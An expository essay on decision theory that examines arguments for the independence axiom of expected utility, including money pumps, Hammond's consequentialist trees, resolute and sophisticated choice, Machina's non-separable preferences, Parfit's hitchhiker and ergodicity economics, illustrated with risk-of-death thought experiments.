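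A risk of death makes it harder to identify what the woman loses, because if she pays a fee and then dies, she may have lost nothing she cares about.

### Raiffa's coin toss

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave an early version of the argument in *Decision Analysis* (1968). *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) generalises it. The argument works well on the patient who squares probabilities and assigns a utility of 0 to death, 1 to ten years of life and 5 to thirty years.

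Suppose she has to choose a drug now, in case she needs it later. If she has a mild disease, she has an 80% chance of living ten years without treatment. She then prefers the safe drug, which scores 1 against 0.85 for the gamble. If she has a severe disease, she has an 80% chance of dying before any drug can help. The safe drug then scores 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 and the gamble 0.1² × 5 = 0.05, so she prefers the gamble. In both cases, she would accept a little nausea tonight to get the drug she prefers.

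She thinks the two diseases equally likely, and will learn which one she has before she chooses. Here are two plans she could follow:

| Plan | Ten years | Thirty years | Death | Nausea tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drug if mild, gamble if severe | 50% | 5% | 45% | Yes |
| Gamble if mild, safe drug if severe | 50% | 5% | 45% | No |

If she follows her preferences after the diagnosis, she carries out the first plan, even though the second gives her the same chances without the nausea.

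This isn't yet a money pump, because the first plan can turn out better. For example, if the disease is mild and she needs treatment, the safe drug may save her when the gamble would have killed her. Gustafsson adds an exploiter who, before the diagnosis, offers her the second plan with no option to switch drugs, if she accepts half the nausea that switching would bring. She foresees that she would otherwise switch and suffer all of it, so she accepts. She now has half the nausea whatever happens, though she could have had the same drugs with none.

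### Hammond's trees

In 1988 Peter Hammond derived independence without an exploiter. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, published a summary of the proof that the AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote and Hammond called very good. It gives these premises for a rule that tells the agent which choices are acceptable:

- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable choices lead to the same consequences in both, however differently the trees branch.
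- Consistency: at each choice node, the agent chooses as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite tree with consequences of the relevant kind.

The rule must also permit at least one option at every choice node. Hammond's "consistency" is close to what we have called separability. His consequentialism takes the place of both reduction and dynamic consistency.

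Independence follows much as in Landsburg's argument in stages. Suppose the woman with $900,000 and no heirs could face either of two decision trees. In the first, she faces a gun with four bullets and can pay $400,000 to remove one. In the second, her kidnappers first fire a gun with three bullets at her. If she survives, they bring out a gun with two bullets and offer to remove both for $400,000. In both trees, paying gives her a 1/2 chance of living with $500,000, and refusing gives her a 1/3 chance of living with $900,000.

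Consequentialism implies that she should pay in both trees or in neither. The first gun makes no difference to the later offer, by consistency, so she should pay $400,000 to remove one bullet of four if and only if she would pay it to remove two of two. The same construction works for any other lotteries, so Hammond derives the full form of independence.

Hammond requires every branch at a chance node to have a positive probability. If the first gun held six bullets, the woman would certainly die, so every plan for what to do afterwards would have the same consequence and be acceptable. If consistency still applied at the impossible node where she survives, she would have to find every option there acceptable too. We could put any choice at that node, so she could have no preferences at all. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, explains that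 the restriction avoids this trivial result. The argument therefore covers any chance of survival above zero.

In the same paper, Hammond restates his premises in terms of regret. He borrows an example from Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference seems small, but then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car. Hammond calls a consequence predictably regrettable if it comes from a mistake the agent could have foreseen. This excludes consequences that are due only to bad luck, and it doesn't require the agent to survive and feel the regret. An agent can avoid predictably regrettable consequences in every finite decision tree only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence.

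These premises are strong. Someone who violates independence can deny that the two gun problems call for the same choice. A money pump argument is meant to persuade her with a weaker premise, that she shouldn't knowingly pay for something she could have had for free.

### The $400,000 offer

Suppose the woman would pay $500,000 to remove both bullets from a two-bullet gun, but only $300,000 to remove one bullet from a four-bullet gun. Her kidnappers will fire the three-bullet gun at her and then, if she lives, offer to empty the two-bullet gun for $400,000.

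Before the first shot, she wants to decline the later offer, because accepting it would give her the same lottery as paying $400,000 to remove one of four bullets, and she would not pay that much. If she survives the first shot, she wants to accept, because she would pay more than $400,000 to remove both bullets when there are only two. Her ranking of lotteries stays the same throughout, but surviving changes which lotteries she can get.

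Now let the kidnappers make one more offer before the first shot: for $1,000, they will withdraw the later one. This tree has the shape of Gustafsson's money pump for independence, which goes back to Hammond. Gustafsson doesn't run it with death as the common outcome, so the prices here, and the analysis of them, are not his. This is how she ranks her plans before the first shot:

| Plan | Chance of survival | Wealth if she survives | Rank |
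|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the $1,000 and decline later | 1/3 | $900,000 | Best |
| Pay the $1,000 | 1/3 | $899,000 | Middle |
| Keep the $1,000 and accept later | 1/2 | $500,000 | Worst |

A resolute chooser keeps the $1,000 and declines the later offer, so she gets the plan she ranked best. A naive chooser also keeps the $1,000, because she expects to decline the offer, but then accepts it. She ends up with the plan she ranked worst, although it gives her the best chance of surviving.

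A sophisticated chooser knows she would accept the later offer, so she thinks she can only choose between the middle plan and the worst one. She therefore pays the $1,000, although she could have had the same chance of survival for free by declining both offers.

She would pay much more than $1,000 if she had to. Suppose she values a lottery by multiplying a weight for her chance of survival by the square root of her wealth. Her $300,000 price means she is indifferent between a 1/2 chance of living with $600,000 and a 1/3 chance of living with $900,000, so the smaller chance has to come with 1.5 times the wealth. A 1/3 chance of living with $750,000 is then as good as a 1/2 chance of living with $500,000, so she would pay up to $150,000 to be rid of the offer.

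The naive chooser avoided this fee, but another scheme would exploit her. Suppose she has signed a contract to buy the two bullets for $400,000 if she survives the first gun. She pays $1,000 to cancel it before the first shot and another $1,000 to restore it afterwards. She ends up with the same contract and $2,000 less. A sophisticated chooser would foresee that she would restore the contract, so she wouldn't pay to cancel it. Gustafsson therefore designed a pump in which an agent pays because she has foresight.

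Kidnappers who only wanted money wouldn't sell her the withdrawal for $1,000, because leaving the later offer open gives them a 1/2 chance of collecting $400,000. But Gustafsson compares her outcome with what she would have had by refusing every offer, and by that standard she gives them $1,000 for nothing. He doesn't claim that people are likely to meet such exploiters. He assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, because being rational shouldn't depend on the luck of never facing that situation.

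### Which form of independence the arguments reach

Gustafsson distinguishes several forms of the independence axiom, and his arguments for the stronger forms need more assumptions. All his money pumps assume separability, backward induction, and the principle that one shouldn't pay for what one could have had for free. They also assume that an agent who prefers one lottery to another would pay some small amount to get the one she prefers.

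His sequential dominance arguments replace most of this with the single principle that, at every node she could reach, an agent doesn't follow a plan if she prefers the lottery another available plan would give her.

| Form of independence | Further assumptions in the money pump | Further assumptions in the sequential dominance argument |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing both options with Z never reverses a preference | None | None |
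| Replacing one common outcome with another never reverses a preference | Making every outcome of a lottery worse makes the lottery worse | The same, and a small price never reverses a preference |
| An agent who prefers X to Y also prefers X mixed with Z to Y mixed with Z | Completeness, transitivity, and making one outcome worse makes a lottery worse | The same, and a small price never reverses a preference |
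| X is at least as good as Y exactly when this holds for their mixtures with Z | As in the row above, and the agent always minds paying | As in the row above |

The woman with the $400,000 offer violates even the weakest form of independence, so the simplest argument applies to her. The patient's two drug choices violate the form in the second row, the one Allais's examples challenge.

Expected utility theory needs at least the third row. Gustafsson shows this with a theory that he admits is implausible. We can adapt it to an agent who values a lottery by the chance of a good life minus the chance of death, and counts any negative result as 0. She prefers a good life, worth 1, to a dull one, worth 0. If each is mixed with a 1/2 chance of death, both mixtures are worth 0, so she is indifferent between them. She never reverses a preference, but no utility function fits her choices.

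The argument against her starts with a slightly worse version of the good life, which she still prefers to the dull one. If making one outcome worse makes a lottery worse, the mixture with this version must rank below the original mixture, and therefore below the mixture with the dull life. This reverses her preference between the two lives, so the simple money pump applies. She can avoid it only by saying that a small improvement to the life she might live is worth nothing once she has an even chance of dying, which few people would believe.

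### A fee that costs nothing if she dies

It is less clear that the sophisticated woman is worse off for paying $1,000. Compare paying with declining both offers:

| What happens | Probability | If she pays | If she declines both offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first gun kills her | 1/2 | Dead | Dead |
| The second gun kills her | 1/6 | Dead | Dead |
| She survives both | 1/3 | Alive with $899,000 | Alive with $900,000 |

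She has no heirs, so she loses something only in the last row. Paying leaves her worse off than declining both offers if she survives, and makes no difference if she dies, which has probability 2/3.

Gustafsson's principle, as he states it, doesn't cover this case. It prohibits paying for a "souring" of something the agent could have had for free, and a souring must be certain to be worse in some respect she cares about. The $1,000 fee isn't certain to make anything worse for her.

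One remedy is to make her lose something other than money. Gustafsson says the loss can be in anything the agent cares about. Suppose the kidnappers will withdraw the later offer if she holds her hand in ice water for a minute before the first shot. She feels the cold whether or not she survives. Her final outcomes include her past, so she can rank a minute of pain followed by death below death without the pain. If she does, her loss is certain. Money would also work if she would otherwise have spent it on a good dinner that evening.

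So the uncertainty comes from the form the loss takes. She could avoid every sure loss of this kind only if she were indifferent to anything that happens to her before a shot that kills her. Few people are, since most care whether a dying patient is in pain.

We could also keep the $1,000 fee and use a weaker standard of loss. On this standard, often called weak dominance, she shouldn't knowingly choose a plan that is worse than another available plan in some state with positive probability and better in none.

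Someone who violates independence seems to have no reason to reject this. The woman prefers a 1/3 chance of living with $900,000 to a 1/3 chance of living with $899,000. Gustafsson points out that Lara Buchak, who defends preferences like those in Allais's example, accepts a stronger dominance principle than the ones he uses. His argument for the third form of independence also assumes that making one outcome worse makes a lottery worse. In a footnote, he allows a money pump in which the exploiter gets the money only with some probability but risks nothing.

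Weak dominance isn't quite enough, though. Gustafsson describes infinite series of trades in which even agents who maximise expected utility have to give up a sure benefit. So ending up with less than one could have had isn't always a sign of irrationality. For Gustafsson, the sign is giving an exploiter something for nothing.

The fee also passes this test. If the kidnappers collect it in advance, they gain $1,000 in every row of the table, including the rows where she dies, so their gain is certain even though her loss is not. If they collect it only from survivors, their gain is uncertain too, but they still risk nothing.

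The other way to avoid the problem is to have no fee. In the simplest sequential dominance argument, the woman faces the first gun and then, if she survives, the $400,000 offer, with no chance to have it withdrawn. The principle about plans requires that she not plan to accept, because before the first shot she prefers the lottery she would get by declining. It also requires that she not decline after surviving, because by then she prefers to accept. She must violate one of these requirements, whatever money is worth to her after death.

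This argument depends on what she would do, not only on what she does. If the first gun kills her, she never chooses between accepting and declining. But Gustafsson defines following a plan by how an agent would choose at each node if she reached it, so she would still have violated the principle. He can answer the objection that she has no choice of plans while the kidnappers are firing the first gun by adding an earlier choice.

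The argument needs fewer assumptions than the money pump but is less likely to persuade anyone. A woman who violates independence already knows she wants one thing before the first shot and another after it. The principle only states that this conflict is irrational, whereas the fee in the money pump was meant to show her what is wrong with it.

### When she has heirs

If the woman cares about money she leaves behind, paying the $1,000 makes her worse off even if she dies, because her daughter inherits $899,000 instead of $900,000. Her loss is then certain, so Gustafsson's principle applies as he states it.

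She doesn't have to care much about what happens to her money after she dies. Suppose she has no children but has named a cat shelter in her will, and mildly prefers that it get more money. That preference is enough to make the loss certain. But it would be strange if her attitude to the guns were irrational while the shelter was in her will and became rational when she removed it. This is a reason to think that the rationality of her attitude doesn't depend on whether the loss is certain.

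But heirs also weaken the evidence that she violates independence in the first place. Prices of $500,000 and $300,000 are exactly what we would expect from a woman who maximises expected utility, if each dollar she has while alive is worth 1, being alive is worth another 1,200,000, and each dollar she leaves to her daughter is worth 2/3. Here is how she values paying $400,000 at different points:

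| Situation | Expected utility if she pays | Expected utility if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| One gun with four bullets, payment before the shot | About 1,017,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Before the three-bullet gun, payment only if she survives it | 1,150,000 | 1,100,000 |
| After surviving the three-bullet gun | 1,700,000 | 1,600,000 |

She refuses to pay $400,000 to remove one of four bullets, but she wants to accept the later offer both before and after the first shot. She doesn't change her mind about that offer, so the kidnappers have no reversal to exploit, and she wouldn't pay them anything to withdraw it.

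The two cases differ in when she pays. With the four-bullet gun, she pays first, so her daughter gets $400,000 less if she dies. In the sequence, the first gun can kill her before she has paid anything. We therefore can't tell from her two prices whether someone could exploit her. We would have to ask her, before the first shot, what she wants to do about the later offer.

### Whether foresight is a defence

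In *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, a Swedish article on criticism by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, Rabinowicz (1995) argues that an agent who violates independence can avoid dynamic inconsistency, in the sense of starting plans and then abandoning them, if she takes her own future behaviour into account when she plans. The sophisticated woman is consistent in this sense because she pays the $1,000 and is not tempted at any later choice to abandon her plan.

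Foresight also saves her from the plan she ranked worst, so she can answer the objection that agents who violate independence stumble into outcomes they wanted to avoid. But her preferences before and after the first shot still conflict, and she pays $1,000 to manage the conflict. If nobody offers to withdraw the later offer, foresight doesn't help her, because she can see that she is moving towards the plan she ranked worst but can't prevent it.

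Her defenders can reply that the $1,000 wasn't wasted, because she couldn't have had the same result for free. Declining both offers was the best plan, but she had no way to make herself decline the second. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational, given her preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves, since they are the only reason she can't rely on herself to decline.

The philosopher Brian Hedden compares an agent at different times to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational people both end up worse off than they could have been. If ending up worse off doesn't make either player irrational, perhaps it doesn't make the agent irrational either. Gustafsson replies that the players want different things, whereas the agent in his money pumps has the same preferences throughout.

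This reply is less convincing for independence than for other axioms. An agent with cyclic preferences ranks the same final options in the same way at every step. But the woman prefers to decline the $400,000 offer before the first shot and to accept it afterward, even though her ranking of lotteries has not changed.

Another objection, which Gustafsson attributes to Johanna Thoma, is that the argument relies on two standards of choosing well. Thoma argues that neither standard supports the whole argument, and that the two conflict for agents who violate independence. The first standard is that an agent should always bring about the lottery she most prefers among those still open to her. This supports backward induction, and implies that the woman should accept once she has survived. The second is that an agent should do well by her preferences over the lotteries that were open at the start.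 This supports the complaint about the $1,000, but implies that the woman should decline.

Gustafsson thinks one can accept both standards, because they never conflict for an agent who maximises expected utility. He set out to prove that the woman has to violate one of them, but his argument will persuade her only if she accepts both. If she thinks that being rational means choosing well from the options still open to her, she can regard the $1,000 as an ordinary expense, like buying a lock for the drinks cabinet.

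She could save the $1,000 by rejecting separability. *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (Rabinowicz 1995) proposes "wise choice", in which an agent uses foresight and may adjust her preferences to fit her plan. Wise choice gives up both separability and the assumption that a decision tree is equivalent to a single choice among complete plans at the start. If the woman foresees that her preferences will adjust this way, she can keep her money and decline the later offer.

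## Whether the survivor should care about the branch in which it would have died

An agent that rejects separability can violate independence and still keep to its plans, so no one can make it pay to change its mind. But its later choices then have to take into account a death that did not happen.

The woman in the roulette problem gives a survival chance of p the weight p/(2 − p), and values each option by multiplying that weight by the square root of her wealth. She has $900,000 and a 1/2 chance of being executed. If her kidnappers spare her, they will offer to remove the one bullet from a three-chamber gun for $600,000. She plans to refuse, but once they have spared her she wants to accept.

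Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that an agent like her shouldn't drop the execution from her calculation just because she escaped it. A risk that she bore is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", which doesn't make it irrelevant. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, sets out the formal version. At the later node, the agent puts the whole original probability distribution back into the function that she used at the start, including the branches she has escaped:

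| When the woman evaluates | Accept | Refuse | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the kidnappers decide | 1/3 × 548 ≈ 183 | 1/5 × 949 ≈ 190 | Refuse |
| After they spare her, ignoring the execution | 1 × 548 = 548 | 1/2 × 949 ≈ 474 | Accept |
| After they spare her, counting the execution | 1/3 × 548 ≈ 183 | 1/5 × 949 ≈ 190 | Refuse |

On Machina's proposal she uses the last row, so she refuses because she prefers to, and needs no willpower to keep to her plan.

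Machina also thinks it is unfair to assume separability when arguing against someone who violates independence. Such a person already denies that she can value one branch without looking at the others. Separability would require her to do so at a later time, so an argument that assumes it is unlikely to persuade her. This is a good reply to anyone who treats separability as obvious, but it doesn't give the survivor a reason to care about the branch in which it would have died.

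### The mother and the coin

Machina's best-known example is meant to give a reason for caring about a branch that didn't happen. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. This violates independence, which requires her to be indifferent between giving the treat to Abigail and tossing a coin, since she likes both outcomes equally.

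Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, describes what happens next. The coin favours Abigail, and Benjamin asks his mother to toss it again. If she ignored the first toss, she would have to agree, since she prefers tossing the coin to handing over the treat. She would have to agree after every later toss for the same reason, so no one would ever get the treat. Instead, she refuses and tells Benjamin that he has had his chance.

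Her preference for the coin is common. Naecker describes two equally deserving households that will share twenty lottery tickets, one of which will win. One household already holds ten tickets that it did nothing to earn. Most people who have to allocate the remaining ten strictly prefer to give them all to the household with none.

The mother seems right to take the toss into account, but it is doubtful that her reason applies to the woman whom the kidnappers spared. The toss gave Benjamin a fair chance, and he is still there to complain if his mother treats him unfairly. Refusing to have the bullet removed is not a way for the woman to be fair to anyone, because she was the only person in danger of execution, and she would now rather pay to have it removed.

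The mother also has less at stake than the woman. She is indifferent about who gets the treat, so she loses nothing by keeping to the result of the toss. The woman has to give her escape more weight than a 1/3 chance of death.

The mother might not violate independence at all, since she can rank "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" above "Abigail gets the treat because her mother chose her". If the woman can draw a similar distinction about her escape, she doesn't need Machina's defence either.

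Etchart-Vincent mentions that Machina's other examples include eating pizza and watching films. Someone who has just eaten a pizza wants another one less because she is full. A risk of execution needn't have any such lasting effect. Suppose the kidnappers toss their coin while the woman is asleep. She wakes up exactly as she would have if they had never considered killing her, but on Machina's view she has to ask what happened overnight before she can work out how much to pay for the bullet.

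### Which risks to remember

It is also unclear how far back she should look. Suppose she had a chance q of reaching the offer alive. If she counts everything that might have killed her on the way, the most she will pay to remove the bullet is:

| Chance q of getting this far | Highest price |
|---|---|
| 1 (no earlier danger) | $675,000 |
| 1/2 | $576,000 |
| 1/10 | $514,000 |
| 1/1,000 | About $500,000 |

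An agent with the same square-root utility who maximises expected utility would pay $500,000 in every row. So the more past danger the woman counts, the more closely she follows expected utility theory, which she rejects. This happens because her weights are almost proportional to small probabilities. It doesn't happen to every agent who violates independence, since one who squares probabilities would pay the same price in every row.

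If the woman counts only the execution, she has to explain why she leaves out the illness she survived as a child and every car journey since. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), which argues that we should give up the axiom, makes this complaint about agents who fix a plan and keep to it, because they need a special time at which they fixed it. In a toy problem, that time can be the start of the game, but the woman had already faced other risks before she was kidnapped.

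Few people seem to choose as Machina proposes. Etchart-Vincent reports that in the few experiments available by 2002, people mostly satisfied separability and violated dynamic consistency. They ignored the risks they had already faced and changed their plans.

### Resolute choice and the later self

McClennen's resolute chooser would also refuse the kidnappers' offer, and Lotito treats the two proposals as substantially equivalent. But Machina's agent refuses because he prefers to, while McClennen's agent, at least as Etchart-Vincent describes him, refuses because that was the plan, and may have to make an effort since part of him would rather accept.

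Why should a living agent act on a preference it no longer has? The woman made her plan when she might have been executed, and she can now make sure she lives.

McClennen treats the earlier and later selves as partners who can both gain if the later one cooperates. To check whether both do gain, suppose first that the kidnappers would have withdrawn their offer in exchange for $1,000 paid in advance. A sophisticated chooser would have paid, and would now have a 2/3 chance of living with $899,000. A resolute chooser has the same chance of living with $900,000, which is better for both selves.

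Now suppose the kidnappers never offered to withdraw. Keeping to the plan is worth 474 to the survivor, and abandoning it is worth 548. Only the earlier self gains from the plan, so McClennen's condition fails. His argument shows that resolve is better than paying for commitment, but it doesn't show that the survivor should be resolute when she had no commitment to buy.

Etchart-Vincent gives another argument, drawing on the psychologist George Ainslie. People keep private rules because each violation makes the next one easier. If the woman abandons this plan, she may find it harder to trust herself later. This is at least a reason she has now. But the benefits of trusting herself are in the future, and refusing gives her a 1/3 chance of dying before she gets any of them. If they are still large enough to make refusing worthwhile, they should be counted in her final outcomes, and she then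 prefers to refuse.

### Thoma on what the agent is trying to achieve

The objection to resolute choice assumes that an agent should act on her present preferences among lotteries. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Thoma questions this assumption. An instrumentally rational agent takes good means to her ends, so we first need to know which of the woman's attitudes set her ends. Her attitudes to lotteries may be among them, or she may have ends only among outcomes, such as staying alive and keeping her money, and value lotteries only as means to those outcomes.

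Thoma argues that if attitudes to lotteries count as ends, we can't defend even the most modest principles of choice. Someone might want certainty so much that she prefers a guaranteed bad outcome to a lottery that would give her something better whatever happened. We couldn't criticise her for this, because certainty would be one of her ends.

So Thoma adopts the other view for the sake of argument, which leaves an agent a lot of freedom. Her example is the Cookie Monster, who cares only about how many cookies he eats. He can either keep 40 cookies or give them up for a coin toss that could win him 100. Neither choice seems irrational, since it isn't clear which one serves his desire for cookies better. But giving up 99 cookies for the same toss would be irrational.

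On this view, the sophisticated woman makes a mistake when she pays $1,000 to have the later offer withdrawn, because paying violates weak dominance, a principle Thoma accepts.

But she can avoid this mistake without satisfying independence. Once the kidnappers have spared her, she can refuse the offer even though she would prefer to accept it. Both options are reasonable ways to pursue life and money, and nothing requires her to follow her preference between them. The argument for independence therefore fails whichever view we take, because either we can't show that paying the fee is irrational, or she can avoid paying it and keep her preferences.

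This answers the objection to resolute choice, but it leaves preferences among lotteries with very little role in choice. Thoma also rules out extreme risks, and when the risk is of death, it matters which risks count as extreme. Someone who maximises expected utility could refuse to pay $600,000 to escape a 1/3 chance of dying if she valued money highly enough, so the woman's refusal may fall within the limits. A plan to refuse to pay even $1 for the same protection probably wouldn't. Thoma grants that adopting separable preferences is still a good way to avoid the fee.

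### Parfit's hitchhiker

In the roulette cases, nothing the survivor does can affect whether she survived. The probability of execution was 1/2 whether she was going to accept the later offer or refuse it. A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit changes this.

A traveller stranded in the desert will die without help. A driver stops, but he will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $100 when they arrive. She has no money with her and no way to make a binding promise. She cares only about her money and her own life, which she values at $1 million.

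She reasons by backward induction, starting with what she would do in town. She would already be safe, so paying would only cost her $100, and she would refuse. The driver predicts this and leaves her to die. It would have been much better for her to be someone who pays.

Suppose the driver's predictions are right 95% of the time:

| What she would do in town | Chance of rescue | Expected value |
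|---|---|---|
| Pay | 95% | 0.95 × $999,900 = $949,905 |
| Refuse | 5% | 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000 |

Being a payer is better for her as long as he is right more than about 50.0025% of the time.

Independence doesn't settle this case, because it compares lotteries that share an outcome with the same probability. Here a payer has a 5% chance of dying in the desert and a refuser has a 95% chance. The traveller can satisfy all four axioms and want, while in the desert, to be someone who pays, yet not want to pay once in town. An agent who maximised expected utility never had this problem in the trees of the earlier sections, because the probabilities at each chance node didn't depend on what she would do afterwards.

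### Whether the traveller should pay

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes. Paying in town can't cause the driver to have stopped, so under the theory she should refuse. If she can foresee this, she should look for a way to commit herself to paying while she is still in the desert, and she would pay a great deal for one.

A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* imagines a trader who offers an agent stranded in the desert a deal: she gives him $999,999, and he gives her $100.01 if she pays the driver. She now gains a cent by paying, so the driver rescues her, and she is $1.01 better off than if she had died. An agent disposed to pay without the deal would have kept the $999,999.

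The commenter then has the trader promise her two cents for not paying, which removes her incentive, and sell her a new incentive for another $999,999. But this works repeatedly only if she keeps failing to expect the next offer. Another commenter pointed out that any agent that keeps making wrong predictions loses money, and the first commenter agreed that she would be fooled only a limited number of times.

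The first payment is still a serious loss, and the traveller who makes it maximises expected utility. She has paid for a rescue she could have had for $100. If a loss like this always counted against an agent's preferences, it would count against hers, even though they satisfy independence. It seems more natural to blame how she chooses.

A resolute chooser plans in the desert to pay and then pays in town. McClennen's condition fits this case much better than it fits roulette, because both selves gain from the plan. Without the plan, the later self would probably not exist.

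She may still be unable to form the plan. In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, someone offers you a fortune if tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You get the money for the intention, whether or not you later drink. Tomorrow you will have no reason to drink, and if you know that tonight, it is hard to see how you can intend to. The traveller has the same problem unless having made a plan is itself a reason to carry it out.

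Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, doesn't require the agent to have a plan. An updateless agent evaluates policies without updating on her observations, then follows the one that looks best. Evaluated this way, paying is worth $949,905 and refusing is worth $50,000, so she pays.

Suppose the traveller was unconscious when the driver found her, and he judged her character from the letters in her bag. She wakes up in town and he explains what happened. If she is a resolute chooser, she has no plan to keep to unless she made a general one long before, whereas an updateless agent would pay him even without a plan.

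The survivor has a better reason to care about the desert than the woman had to care about her execution, because being disposed to pay makes rescue more likely. About 95 out of a hundred travellers who would pay reach town, compared with five out of a hundred who would refuse, whereas a disposition to refuse the kidnappers' offer saves no one from execution. A critic can still object that the traveller is already in town and that her $100 won't save her now. That is true, and the updateless agent accepts it, but she pays because of what paying does for her across all the cases in which the driver might have judged her.

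### Does updateless choice give up independence?

*On The Independence Axiom* treats cases like this as evidence against the axiom. The post quotes the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who wrote in 2022 that every argument for utility he knew of assumes an agent stops caring about worlds in which its observations went differently. Updateless agents still care about those worlds, so the post concludes that they violate independence.

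One reply is that they satisfy it when they choose policies. The traveller's table shows this, because she multiplied the value of each outcome by its probability and chose the policy with the higher total, which is expected utility applied to policies.

The woman with the kidnappers can make the same calculation. If she maximises expected utility and chooses the best policy for the whole problem, accepting the $600,000 offer is worth 1/2 × 548 = 274 and refusing is worth 1/3 × 949 ≈ 316. If she considers only the situation after they spare her, both numbers double. She refuses either way, so counting the branch in which she is executed doesn't change her choice. It would matter only if she already violated independence in how she ranked policies, and updateless reasoning gives her no reason to do that.

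Wei Dai says in a comment on the post that updateless decision theory came partly from asking what happens without the independence axiom. His original write-up still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, as a placeholder until someone solved the problem, which as far as he knows is still open.

In the comments, the post's author also distinguishes the question of how to value a probability distribution over outcomes from the question of how to work out which distribution an act leads to. He says any answer to the first can be combined with any answer to the second. The independence axiom concerns the first question, while Parfit's hitchhiker concerns the second. If he is right, it is hard to see how the hitchhiker could be a reason to give up the axiom.

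The post's more direct argument that other branches matter is that a good chance of a large sum on one branch serves as a safety net, so the agent can take more risk on the other. Commenters objected that people in Allais's example do the opposite, playing safe when the shared outcome is $1 million and gambling when it is nothing. They also objected that money on one branch doesn't help someone who ends up on another. If the kidnappers had been equally likely to let the woman go home, that would have been good news beforehand, but it wouldn't help her once she was facing the gun.

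### Ergodicity economics and ruin

The post's other main example comes from the physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators, who call their approach ergodicity economics. They object to averaging over many possible outcomes when an agent lives through only one series of them.

Suppose a bet has an even chance of raising your wealth by 50% or cutting it by 40%. On average you gain 5% a round. But one win and one loss multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over a long series you lose about 5% a round. If you start with $100,000 and play ten rounds, your average final wealth is about $163,000 and your median is about $59,000. According to ergodicity economics, you should maximise the long-run growth rate and therefore decline the bet.

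This amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth when bets multiply wealth, and expected money when bets add or subtract fixed sums. The post argues that such an agent violates independence because how it values one gamble depends on what other gambles it faces. It claims that the agent is safe from exploitation because it keeps to a strategy for the whole series. It also claims that the agent escapes the objection to resolute choice, since its preference was always about the whole trajectory and never changes.

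But agents who maximise expected utility keep to their plans too. One commenter points out that the post would need a case in which re-evaluating at a later node favours leaving the plan, but the ergodicity agent stays with it. Another notes that someone with logarithmic utility would decline the bet above and still satisfy independence.

The post's author replies that the two agents differ over bets for fixed sums, where the agent following ergodicity economics is indifferent to risk and the agent with logarithmic utility is not. The commenter thinks this counts against ergodicity economics, since an agent who doesn't mind risking half its wealth on one bet is exposing itself to ruin. A third commenter argues that the approach can't compare a fixed-sum bet with a proportional one, so it violates completeness. The author rejects this, saying each kind of bet gets its own formula.

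The case about ruin is easier to assess. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a bet on heads either doubles your stake or loses it. Staking everything each round maximises your expected money. After ten rounds, you have on average about 6.2 times what you started with, but there is a 99.4% chance that you have nothing. Your money's long-run growth rate is highest if you stake 20% of it each round, which is the fraction given by the Kelly criterion.

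This is a good argument against maximising expected money, but expected utility theory doesn't require anyone to do that. Someone whose utility is the square root of her final wealth would stake about 38% each round and would never go broke. She can also treat all ten rounds as a single choice of a rule for how much to stake after each possible series of results. Going broke in the third round and sitting out the other seven is then one of the histories she assigns a utility. If she thinks ruin is worse than having no money, because of what it would do to her family, she can give that history a lower utility.

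Maximising the growth rate works badly when ruin is possible. The logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving a bettor with nothing scores as badly as one that is certain to. A commenter argues that maximising long-run growth is right only for someone who thinks losing her last dollar is infinitely bad. If we treated death the same way, the rule couldn't rank two options that both carried some risk of it. The rule also relies on a long series of bets, which someone who may die after the next one can't count on.

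## A risk of death in every period

The roulette player risked death once or twice, but an ordinary person runs some risk of dying every year. Any plan she makes depends on her surviving long enough to carry it out, and she can change it each year that she is still alive.

### Mortality as a discount rate

In 1965, the economist Menahem Yaari added an uncertain length of life to the theory of saving. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, credits that work with the idea that, under expected utility, a risk of death affects choices in the same way as impatience.

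Suppose a woman has a 90% chance of surviving each year, and her utility is the sum of what she enjoys in each year she is alive. From today's standpoint, a pleasure t years away has a weight of

δᵗ × 0.9ᵗ

where δ is her pure time preference, the factor by which she would shrink a benefit for each year of delay even if she were certain to receive it. If δ is 1, she isn't impatient at all. But she saves and spends like an immortal who cares 10% less about each year than about the one before. Her choices reveal only the product of the two factors, just as her bets revealed only the product of probability and utility.

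She also keeps to her plans. Take δ to be 1 and treat dollars as utility. She can have $100 in one year or $121 in two:

| When she evaluates | $100 at the earlier date | $121 at the later date |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0.81 × 121 ≈ 98.0 |
| After surviving a year | 100 | 0.9 × 121 = 108.9 |

She waits in both cases. Surviving the first year divides both values by 0.9, because she would have received neither reward if she had died that year. Both options carry the same probability of death in that year, so by independence it can't affect her choice. The value of 0 for years when she is dead doesn't matter here either, although it would if her choices affected how long she lived.

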